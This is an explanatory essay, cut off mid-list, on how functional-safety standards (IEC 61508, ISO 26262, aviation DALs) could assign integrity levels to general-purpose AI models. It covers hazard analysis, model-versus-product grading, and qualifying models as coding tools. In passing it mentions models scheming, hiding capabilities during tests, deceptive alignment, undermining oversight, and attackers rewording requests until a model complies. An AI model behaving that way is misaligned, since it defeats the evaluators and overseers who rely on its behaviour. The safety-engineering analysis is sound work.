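# Assigning a safety integrity level to a general-purpose AI model with no defined use

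## What an integrity level is and how three standards derive one

A safety integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must build and check a part of a system whose failure could hurt people. Engineers assign such grades to the shutdown equipment of chemical plants, the electronics of cars and the flight controls of airliners. More dangerous failures call for more rigor, so an airliner's autopilot warrants far more scrutiny than a passenger's reading lamp.

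The most general scheme is IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic and programmable safety equipment of any kind. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, adapts that scheme to road vehicles, with automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels, from DAL E to DAL A. The last level in each range is the strictest. "Integrity level" is the general term for all of them.

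All these grades come from a hazard analysis. Engineers list a system's hazards, which are states that can lead to harm under certain surrounding conditions, then rate the harm and its likelihood and use the ratings to determine a level. This requires an operating context, which consists of the system a component sits in, the environment it works in and the function it performs. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and has no single fixed function, reaches its buyers without any of this context. The same model may write a birthday card and summarize a patient's medication history. Anyone setting a level for such a model has to know exactly where the standards use context, because an assumption may be able to replace some of it.

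### What a level attaches to

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, a specific action that keeps equipment out of a dangerous state or brings it back to a safe one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of IEC 61508's Part 5, gives the example of a valve that opens to let water into a vessel when the temperature reaches a set point. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, an account from the SLAC accelerator laboratory, divides every safety function requirement into what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. The SIL expresses the required dependability.

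A function's level determines what its developers must do. Carrone writes that SIL 1 requires basic sound engineering: a quality system, repeatable and documented processes, thorough verification and validation, a record of decisions and results, and independent assessment. Higher levels add stricter methods to these requirements. The IEC's draft of Part 1 also sets minimum degrees of independence for the people who verify and assess the work.

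Integrity levels replaced fixed lists of requirements that applied to everyone. Those lists became hard to write as applications multiplied, and they were too conservative for some applications. Assessing the risk of each application was supposed to prevent both over-design and under-design. Integrity levels therefore exist to fit requirements to context, and a level that ignored context would bring back the problem they were meant to solve.

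### Why software gets rigor and not a measured failure rate

Bell, who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, divides equipment failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic failures come from causes such as errors in specification and design, which make a system fail when particular conditions arise.

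Random failures can be measured by testing. A manufacturer can test a thousand relays, count how many stick, and quote a failure rate. If two relays fail independently, an engineer can multiply their rates to show how much a backup reduces the chance of failure. Software doesn't wear out. Its flaws are present from the first day, and a flaw causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) cites ISO 26262, which defines a systematic failure as one whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or some other relevant factor.

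Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 39 seconds after the flight sequence began. The guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit in 16 bits, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The backup would have been a good defense against a worn part, but it could not protect against a software flaw that both units shared.

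For AI, the more important part of that story is that the developers had carried the software over from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. They already trusted the code that destroyed the new rocket, but its operating context had changed.

A trained model also fails systematically, with training taking the place of design. Its failures can look random because language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. But that randomness is part of the design, and every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same odds of going wrong on the same input. Using one copy to check another seems closer to using Ariane's backup unit, which had the same software fault as the primary, than to adding a second relay.

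Testing can work for modest targets, but it is impractical for severe ones. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows why. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and testers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without one. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion failure-free hours, or roughly 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

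Even a target of one failure in a thousand is hard to test. Testers have to draw cases at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet in service, and they need a reliable way to tell right results from wrong ones. Developers of general-purpose models do count wrong answers on benchmarks. But before release, nobody knows how a benchmark's questions compare with what a hospital or a shipping company will send the model, so the count isn't a failure rate for any particular use.

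Rigor helps because it means testers no longer "know nothing else" about the system. Suppose an assessor has examined the design and is 95 percent confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that n hours without failure then support an expectation of about 10n more. Regulators can also start by accepting confidence for a short period. A new system with few copies in service may need only 100,000 safe hours in its first year, which takes about 10,000 hours of testing, and a year of service without failure then supports the claim for the next year. The whole argument depends on the initial 95 percent confidence, which has to come from understanding how the system works inside.

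In the draft of Part 1, the IEC committee concedes that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but the same paragraph lets a developer who has met all the standard's requirements claim the target rate. Carrone writes that the methods listed for each level are value judgments about what would support a reasonable claim, that following them does not guarantee the rate, and that nobody could prove the software had achieved the rate even if it had. Following the methods does increase confidence. For software, then, a SIL is best read as a target failure rate that a committee has translated into an amount of work.

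### The model and the AI system

"AI" can refer to a model or to a system. The model is the trained component, a set of numerical weights and the code that runs them. The AI system is the product somebody builds around the model, with an interface, tools, safeguards and users. Safety engineers have always worked on systems.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which is work on the model, from "downstream" safety, which is work on a product in its place of use. Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot moves among frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so its builders must limit the force it can apply and consider the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before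 they start work. The robot therefore needs a separate hazard analysis for each setting, and the same code may well need a different integrity level in each.

Developers of general-purpose models assess danger upstream, using frameworks that list capabilities, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack, and set a threshold for each. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities are neither hazards nor failure modes in the engineers' sense, and that in the downstream view nobody can assess a capability's risk outside an application. For example, a model that can acquire computing resources for itself might use them to draw pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. This view seems right for most of what a model does. It seems less right for cases like the bioweapon, on which the frameworks concentrate, because a single ill-intentioned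 user would be enough and the details of the product matter less.

Khlaaf draws an analogy with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. She thinks insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive and against established practice. She proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in bad weather, and for the same reason Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

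### IEC 61508: from a reactor to a SIL

An engineer working under IEC 61508 starts with useful equipment that can also do damage, such as a chemical reactor with its ordinary controls. Deriving a safety integrity level (SIL) numerically takes five steps.

1. Name a hazardous event, for example pressure in the reactor rising beyond what the vessel can bear.
2. Estimate how often the event would happen with no protection. This is the unprotected frequency.
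3. Decide how often people can accept it. This is the tolerable frequency.
4. Divide the tolerable frequency by the unprotected one. The result is the highest probability of failure that the protection may have, and its inverse is the required risk reduction.
5. Take off whatever other measures contribute, and look up the remainder in the standard's bands.

Step 3 is a social decision, and its inputs in the IEC draft include the law, guidance from regulators, industry standards, expert advice, agreement among the parties involved and the views of the people exposed. Companies usually set different targets for employees and for the public. The target for an individual covers all the risks to the most exposed person, so any one safety function gets only a share of it. Where a single event could kill many people, the target is often a line on a graph that plots the number of deaths against the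 frequency of events that kill at least that many people.

The bands, as Carrone gives them, have two columns because some functions act only when something goes wrong, while others act all the time.

| Level | Probability of failing when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
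| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that face a demand no more than once a year, and the right-hand column is for those that work continuously or face more frequent demands. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. For example, a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 fails dangerously about once in 100 million hours.

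Now the reactor. Engineers expect an overpressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if nothing intervenes. The company and its regulator will tolerate 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Dividing gives

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

so the shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. That falls between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and the function needs SIL 3. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, place a similar job at the same level, the last line of protection against overpressure in pipelines.

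The same sensor, software and shutdown valve can need a different SIL when their surroundings change. If the reactor also has a mechanical relief valve that stops nine overpressures in ten, the electronic function faces only 0.01 demands a year. It may then fail on one demand in 200, so SIL 2 is enough. If there is no relief valve, but a school is built next to the fence and the tolerable frequency is cut to a twentieth, the permitted failure probability drops to 0.000025 and the function needs SIL 4. The IEC recognizes no claim for a single system below a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, so if the plant requires a lower one, the engineers must redesign it or add independent protection.

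Many teams don't have frequencies this good, and for them Part 5 also describes the risk graph, a decision tree with four inputs:

- the consequence of the hazardous event;
- how often, or for how much of the time, people are in the danger zone;
- whether they have a chance of avoiding the harm;
- how often the event would occur without the safety function.

In the standard's illustrative graph, consequence has four classes, from a minor injury to a great many deaths. Presence and avoidance have two classes each, and frequency has three. The analyst picks a branch at each fork and ends at a SIL, no requirement, or a finding that one system isn't enough. A team must calibrate the graph before using it. The IEC draft recommends setting the class boundaries so that even a case at the worst edge of every class would meet the risk target. This is very conservative, because few real cases are at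 the worst edge of every class.

The IEC prescribes neither of these methods and does not assign a SIL to any safety function. Part 1 of the draft leaves that choice to people with detailed information about the sector.

### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry's standard leaves out failure frequency; its hazard analysis assumes the malfunction happens and rates what would follow. Analysts at the Volpe Center, a research arm of the US Department of Transportation, list this among the standard's strengths. For software, it also avoids the need for a failure rate, which nobody can supply.

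Engineers first write an item definition, which describes what the system does, where its boundary lies and what it interacts with. They then combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur. Each combination is a hazardous event, to which they give three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
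| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

Exposure is the share of time that a car spends in the situation, regardless of how often the part fails or how many cars carry it. An event with a 0 in any column needs no ASIL. The remaining classes combine as follows, where QM (quality management) means the company's ordinary quality process is sufficient.

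| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 or E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers gives the same answer faster. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

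An airbag might fire without a crash while the car is traveling at motorway speed. A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time at such speeds, so exposure is E4. Fewer than 90 percent of drivers could be expected to keep control when the bag fires, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The engineers then write a safety goal, "the airbag shall not deploy without a crash", and the sensors, chips and code that serve the goal inherit its level. If trials showed that 95 percent of drivers kept control, the rating would fall to C2 and the level to ASIL C. All three ratings concern people, roads and speeds, so an analyst can complete them without seeing the airbag's software.

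Analysts have some freedom in how specifically they define the item. Rau, of the US road safety agency NHTSA, took generic versions of electric power steering and steer-by-wire through this phase of the standard, without a particular car model in mind. But a generic steering system still steers a road vehicle, and from that analysts can identify most of the driving situations and injuries.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behavior but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. This limit matters for AI because a language model that gives a fluent wrong answer may be running exactly as its developers built it. The car industry has a separate standard for the safety of the intended function. McDermid and colleagues describe that standard as a response to systems, some with AI in them, that operate in environments their designers only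 partly know.

### Civil aviation: from a lost function to a DAL

Aircraft makers follow two recommended practices from the engineering society SAE. ARP4754 covers the development process, and ARP4761, now revised as ARP4761A, covers safety assessment methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), accepts both as ways of showing compliance.

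The analysis begins early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the airplane and its systems do, such as controlling pitch, braking or pressurizing the cabin. They suppose that each function fails completely or works incorrectly, and trace the effect on the airplane, the crew and everyone else on board. They account for the phase of flight, the weather and the crew's ability to notice the problem and respond. They also consider combinations of failures, because two that are minor separately can be catastrophic together. They assign each resulting failure condition to one of five classes. The FAA sets a target for each class, and ARP4754 gives the matching development assurance level.

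| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | DAL E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | DAL D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | DAL C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | DAL B |
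| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | DAL A |

Loss of pitch control, where the pilots can no longer raise or lower the nose, is catastrophic because continued safe flight and landing become impossible, no procedure lets the crew recover, and the people on board die. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, a figure originally based on accident statistics, and no single failure may cause it. The pitch control function therefore gets level A. Partial loss of a redundant pitch system, with the pilots still in control but working harder, might rate only as major and get level C.

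Engineers meet the hourly target by combining the failure rates of components, while the DAL deals with mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA explains that inspection and exhaustive tests can find such mistakes in a simple system, but in a complex one, testers either can't determine all the states the system can be in or can't run that many tests. The maker then relies on development assurance. How rigorous this must be depends on the severity of the possible effects, not their frequency. Of the three methods, aviation's therefore needs the least information about likelihood, which would make it attractive for AI if severity were easy to know.

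The FAA exempts emergency lighting and the equipment that helps people get down from the exits, such as escape slides, from its probability rules. This equipment has to work in evacuations, which vary so much that nobody can determine the probabilities, and the agency could not define suitable scenarios for an applicant to analyze. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. This is a useful precedent for components with no definable scenario, although an escape slide, unlike a general-purpose AI model, has a known purpose.

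### What the three methods need

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, identifying the properties of the environment is often the hardest and most fault-prone part of engineering a system. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of these properties. Khlaaf calls evaluating such a model's risk intractable for this reason, given the number of possible applications. The developer does know something about what the model can do, how it behaves on tests and which filters ship with it, but not what will depend on its output. That missing information is an input to nearly every rating in the three standards. In the table, "blank" marks an input that the developer cannot supply at release without making an assumption.

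| Input | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Civil aviation | General-purpose model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and its boundary | Equipment under control | Item definition | Airplane and its systems | **Blank** |
| Function to perform | Safety function | Vehicle function | Each airplane and system function | **Blank** |
| Environment and situations | Site and process | Driving situations | Flight phase, weather | **Blank** |
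| What counts as a failure | Function fails on demand or in operation | Malfunctioning behavior | Loss or malfunction of a function | Partly filled: general rules of behavior, no correct output for each task |
| Hazardous events | From hazard and risk analysis | Malfunction combined with situation | From functional hazard assessment | **Blank**, apart from a few dangerous capabilities |
| Severity of harm | Consequence | S0 to S3 | Five classes | **Blank** |
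| Frequency without protection | Needed | Not used | Not used for the DAL | **Blank** |
| Presence of people, or time in the situation | Occupancy | E0 to E4 | Considered through flight phase | **Blank** |
| Chance of avoiding harm | Needed in the risk graph | C0 to C3 | Crew's ability to respond | **Blank** |
| Tolerable frequency | Set for each application | Not a separate input | Fixed by the FAA for each class | **Blank**: depends on who is at risk |
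| Other safeguards | Reduce the required SIL | Described with the item | Can soften the effect | Partly filled: the developer's own filters, not the buyer's checks |
| Rule that turns ratings into a level | Bands or risk graph | Combination table | Class-to-DAL table | Filled: the published rules are available |

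## Deciding what receives the level: the model, the product or each function

Anyone assigning a safety integrity level to a general-purpose model must first decide what receives it. The level could be assigned to the model itself, once, before release, or to each product that contains the model, such as a hospital's note-taking software. It could also be assigned to each safety function that the model helps perform, in which case one product might have several levels and the model would have none of its own.

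The industrial standards attach levels to functions, but IEC 61508 also has a grade for components. Part 3, in the edition from EVS (2010), the Estonian standards body, requires developers to specify both the software safety functions and the "software systematic capability". Systematic capability runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses how much confidence there is that a component is protected well enough against systematic failures for a function of the matching SIL. The grade applies only to a stated function, and only if the integrator, the company that builds the component into a product, follows the component's safety manual.

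Engineers already distinguish the level a function needs from the level a component can support. The hazard analysis determines the first, and the way the maker built the component determines the second. Much of the dispute over AI models confuses these two levels.

### The case against grading the model

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. The paper draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. On this view, safety comes from how all the parts of a system interact, including the operators and their work instructions, so it is not a property of any single part.

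Dobbe accepts that a model can be reliable by itself, but thinks reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can work exactly as designed and still help a malicious user persecute a minority. Weather models sometimes give pilots a wrong forecast, but flights stay safe because real-time measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes.

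These examples show that nobody can infer a product's safety from its model. They don't rule out grading the model, because for software an integrity level is an amount of work aimed at dependable behavior, not a certificate of safety, and dependable behavior is close to what Dobbe allows a model to have. But the right amount of work can't be determined from the model alone. Dobbe writes that people can express safety goals only for the whole system and must then translate them into requirements on the model. A developer who skips that step may build very carefully and still have no basis for saying how much care is enough. Dobbe's practical advice, which is milder than the slogan, is to build something simpler than a general-purpose model in many safety-critical settings.

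Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model is too big a task without an operating envelope (stated limits on the model's use), so she wants one assessment per application. Reusing one list of hazards across applications wouldn't solve this, because the same hazard can have different sources and consequences in a bank and in a clinic.

Her objection rules out an exhaustive assessment of a model, but an assessor could still examine a few well-chosen applications and limit the level to those. Her comparison with aircraft, where no authority certifies a generic vehicle, leaves out components. The FAA certifies engines and propellers separately from airplanes, and an engine maker need not know every airplane that will carry the engine. The engine comes with operating limits that the airplane's designer must respect. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against a level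 with no stated conditions than against grading a component.

One assessment per application also requires each product to have a specific application. The hospital's note-taking software does, but a general chat assistant accepts nearly the same range of requests as the model inside it. Assigning the level to the product instead of the model therefore still leaves the envelope undefined. Khlaaf offers a list of context categories for defining it, but someone still has to choose the entries.

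Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a reason against assigning the level to the model, and it would apply even to a developer with unlimited time. A phishing email, which tempts its reader to open a harmful link, reads like an ordinary email. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer can stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

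Their argument is mostly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. It also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A model that carries out an intrusion itself, from scanning the target to copying the data, has much more of the context than a model that drafts one email, but it may still be unable to tell a criminal from a company testing its own defenses.

### The case for requirements on the model

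Some hazards are present in every product that uses the model. Aviation engineers call an event such as a fire or a bird strike a "particular risk" because it can disable several systems at once, whatever those systems do. McDermid and colleagues apply the term to the dangerous capabilities of AI models. They add that models trained on the same data probably share limitations, so a product that checks one company's model against another's may have less protection than its designers think.

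*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the general-purpose model and the AI system in separate modules of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.) The model's module covers capabilities that are a concern wherever the model is used, such as helping with a biological attack or undermining human oversight. It supports the system's module, which covers the hazards of a particular place of use.

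Habli and colleagues don't call a model safe or unsafe. They point out in a footnote that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own, since a novice would also need the intent and the materials to build a weapon. For behavior such as hiding capabilities during tests, they want high confidence that the model doesn't do it, then an assessment of the safety risk as soon as the deployment is known. This approach supports requirements on the model that apply in every product, but it doesn't produce one level for the whole model, because a model that never helps with weapons may still get drug doses wrong.

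Another argument for grading the model is that integrators can't inspect it. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't see its weights or training data. Seeing them might not help much, because, as Khlaaf notes, a machine learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Most of the evidence for any level therefore has to come from the developer. But the developer lacks the hospital's knowledge of what a wrong dose would do to its patients. Dobbe considers this separation itself a danger, because outsourcing software distances programmers from the people who understand the setting where it is used.

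Developers also control training, and some hazards are much easier to reduce during training. Habli and colleagues describe a system that learned to recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended a large change in 35 percent of cases, while clinicians made one in 3 percent of the same cases. The researchers added a penalty to the training objective for dose changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, adjusted the inputs and retrained the model. Its share of large changes fell to 8 percent. An integrator with a finished model could have capped the dose changes, but could not have trained the model to account for the cap when recommending treatment.

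The sepsis team knew what to penalize because it started from a hazard at the bedside. The developer of a general-purpose model has the same control over training but knows much less about what to penalize, except for the few hazards that are present in every use. For those hazards, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists measures such as changing the training data to limit weapons knowledge. It also cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used further training to cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Some integrators can also train a model further on their own examples, so the developer doesn't have sole control over training.

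In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, roughly, that some safety interventions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That seems right, and the sepsis case is a good example. But his point concerns where to intervene, and a developer can intervene during training without assigning the model a safety integrity level.

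### Capability tiers and frontier safety cases

Feakins and colleagues see a potential analogue of integrity levels in the tiers that AI developers already use, such as Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The two are only partly alike, because SIL 4 requires very trustworthy equipment, whereas a high tier marks a model as having a dangerous capability and triggers safeguards. If anything in a tier system should receive an integrity level, it is the safeguards that withhold that capability, including the model's training to refuse and the filters around it.

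Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about SILs, and still think equivalent standards for the individual hazards within the tiers could be useful.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the safety cases drafted for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These safety cases are mostly made at deployment and argue that tests have found no dangerous behavior. Safety engineers start by defining the system's scope and context, then continue the argument through development and operation until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aerospace, where confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

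The criticism matters for integrity levels because a level is about how people built something, and a good final test result can't substitute for that. The advice about context is harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues give a worked example whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it with arguments about two hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals). Both could arise in almost any deployment, so the example needs little context. An argument with so little context would not work for a wrong drug dose, because that hazard depends on what the model is used for.

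### Why the function is the best unit

On balance, the level should go to the function, as the standards say, even when the model is general-purpose. The integrator knows what the function protects against and can derive the level it needs. The developer can then say what level the model can support, for what kind of function and under what conditions. A single grade for the model makes sense only as shorthand for that conditional statement.

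Assigning levels to functions also works for hazards that the model brings to every product, if the developer defines a function for each hazard. For example, every product containing the model needs the function "withhold help with building a biological weapon", and the developer is the obvious party to be responsible for it.

A SIL is an imperfect fit because its failure probability assumes that demands arise independently of the equipment's weak points. Overpressure in a reactor occurs regardless of flaws in the shutdown software, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests would then mean very little, so the level would have to specify the rigor required, including in simulated attacks, rather than a failure rate.

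### One model in three roles

If each function receives its own level, the same model can need very different treatment within a single plant. An example is the reactor whose shutdown function needed SIL 3.

If the plant connects a language model to the pressure sensors and lets it trigger the shutdown, the model becomes a component of the safety function. It then has to support SIL 3 unless the engineers redesign the function to rely less on it. Few engineers would propose this arrangement, but it is what people usually have in mind when they ask for a model's SIL.

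Suppose instead that the model monitors the sensors and advises a human operator, while a conventional system handles the shutdown. If bad advice can't disable that system, the model is outside the SIL 3 function. It may still be part of another safety function. For example, if the plant's risk calculation is based on operators catching half of all pressure rises early, and they rely on the model to do so, the model is part of that protection.

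How much a model's wrong advice matters depends on who receives it. A pharmacist may notice an absurd dose that a patient at home would take. Dobbe considers it unrealistic to expect lay users to spot a malfunction, and wants developers and deployers to take responsibility for malfunctions they can foresee. The model's role can also change while the software stays the same, because an operator who stops checking the advice has in effect turned the model from an adviser into a component.

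Finally, a contractor might use the model to write the shutdown controller's code. The model plays no part once the plant is running, so it can't fail on demand, but a mistake it made may remain in the controller. The standards grade such tools separately from the equipment they help to build.

### Grading a model as a development tool

EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification*, a presentation from the safety company UL Solutions, sets out the classes in the standard's second edition. They cover off-line support tools, which engineers use during development:

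- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. Text editors are an example.
- **T2** tools test or verify. A static analyzer, which examines code without running it, can miss a fault but can't create one.
- **T3** tools, such as compilers, generate output that can contribute to the executable code.

A model that writes code is T3, and a model that only reviews code is T2. A model that helps draft requirements would apparently be T1, like a text editor, and T1 tools need no qualification (the process of showing that a tool is fit for its use). This result is uncomfortable because a language model, unlike a text editor, can invent requirements. EL-Sayed similarly criticizes the T1 class because the standard requires no mitigation even where a T1 tool's errors could affect safety.

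For a T3 tool, users need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. A compiler can be checked against a language definition, but a general-purpose model has no comparable account of correct output for every programming task. Users must also qualify each new version, which is awkward if the developer of a hosted model updates it often.

EL-Sayed also objects that the second edition doesn't scale the requirements for T2 and T3 with the SIL. As he presents it, the planned third edition would do so, and would also consider how well users catch the tool's errors. For a SIL 3 function, a code generator would need level 1 of 4 if users catch errors directly in its output, level 2 if they catch them only in something derived from the output, and level 3 if they catch them in neither. For a SIL 4 function, the levels in these three cases would be 1, 3 and 4.

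Carmakers already use this kind of reasoning. Under ISO 26262, engineers first ask whether a tool's malfunction could introduce or miss an error in something safety-related. If so, they rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the possible ratings as high, medium or anything lower. According to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?*, these lead to tool confidence levels TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively, and a tool that can't affect safety is also TCL1. The level indicates how much confidence the tool needs, so TCL3 is the most demanding and TCL1 requires no qualification.

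*Generation and Verification* (2026) applies this to AI coding assistants in car software. Developers must review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before committing it. The tool confidence level (TCL) depends more on the company's checks than on the model. A company that does all this well could argue for TCL1, even if the code serves an ASIL D function, while another that uses the same model but merges its code after only a brief look would be at TCL3.

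This relies heavily on the checks. The assistant in *Generation and Verification* lets developers run its automotive rule checks separately from code generation, but these are the same checks it uses internally. Running them again can confirm a result, but it won't catch a fault that the rules don't cover. If the model also writes the tests, one misread requirement can put the same mistake in both the code and the test. High confidence in detection would need at least one good check that doesn't depend on the model.

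In aviation, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, according to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper from an aviation software forum. DO-330 sets the objectives for qualification, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to meet them where they apply. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. In the scheme that Rapita Systems, a maker of software testing tools, reproduces, the level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the DAL of the software. A tool that could insert an error into airborne code needs TQL-1 for DAL A software, TQL-2 for B, TQL-3 for C and TQL-4 for D.

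| Standard | Model writes code | Model only checks code | What else affects the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | T3 | T2 | Nothing: the class is the same at every SIL |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 to TCL3 | TCL1 to TCL3 | Confidence in catching the tool's errors |
| DO-330, if nobody verifies the output | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TQL-4 or TQL-5 | DAL of the software, and whether the tool replaces other checks |

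AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 was adapted from DO-178, the standard for airborne software. Qualifying a language model at TQL-1 would therefore mean meeting much the same demands as for flight software. Verifying the model's output looks far more practical, because the output is ordinary code that engineers can analyze and test with established methods. Khlaaf warns that many of those methods don't transfer to the model itself.

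This assumes that the model is an off-line tool, used only before the equipment runs. If an AI agent rewrites a plant's control logic during operation, and that logic belongs to a safety function, the agent becomes part of that function and has to support its safety integrity level.

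## Writing down an assumed context for the model

Like AI developers, chipmakers don't know what products their customers will make, and the same microcontroller may end up in an airbag or a window motor. A chipmaker can still obtain an integrity level for a part by writing down its own operating context, called an assumed context, and building the part to the level that context requires. The level holds only if the buyer's product matches the assumptions. A developer could do the same for a general-purpose model, although the method works much better when an engineering company builds the model into a product than when the public uses it directly.

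### The safety element out of context

ISO 26262 calls a part developed in this way a "safety element out of context". *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics manufacturers' association ZVEI, gives microcontrollers and communication software as typical examples. ISO describes the procedure in Part 10 of the standard, which offers guidance and adds no requirements.

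In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues found too little detail in that guidance and worked through a real case. Their component is software for a wheel loader, a construction machine that scoops up and carries material. When the operator presses a button, the software moves the lifting arm to a preset position. Their procedure has six steps.

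1. Assume a use. The developers assumed a machine with a hydraulic arm, a control lever, a button, an angle sensor and a speed signal. They considered it driving fast, making short loading trips and carrying a full bucket.
2. Assume safety goals and a level. The developers identified two hazards to which the software could contribute: the arm might move when nobody intended it to, or a hydraulic leak might go unnoticed and spray flammable mist onto a hot surface. They settled on ASIL A or B for the requirements that followed.
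3. Derive requirements. There were six. For example, the arm must stop within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of the preset position, and the software must switch itself off if a lift takes too long.
4. Publish the assumptions of use, which are conditions that the integrator must confirm or meet before relying on the level. The stopping accuracy, for example, depends on an angle sensor that is accurate to 0.02 radians.
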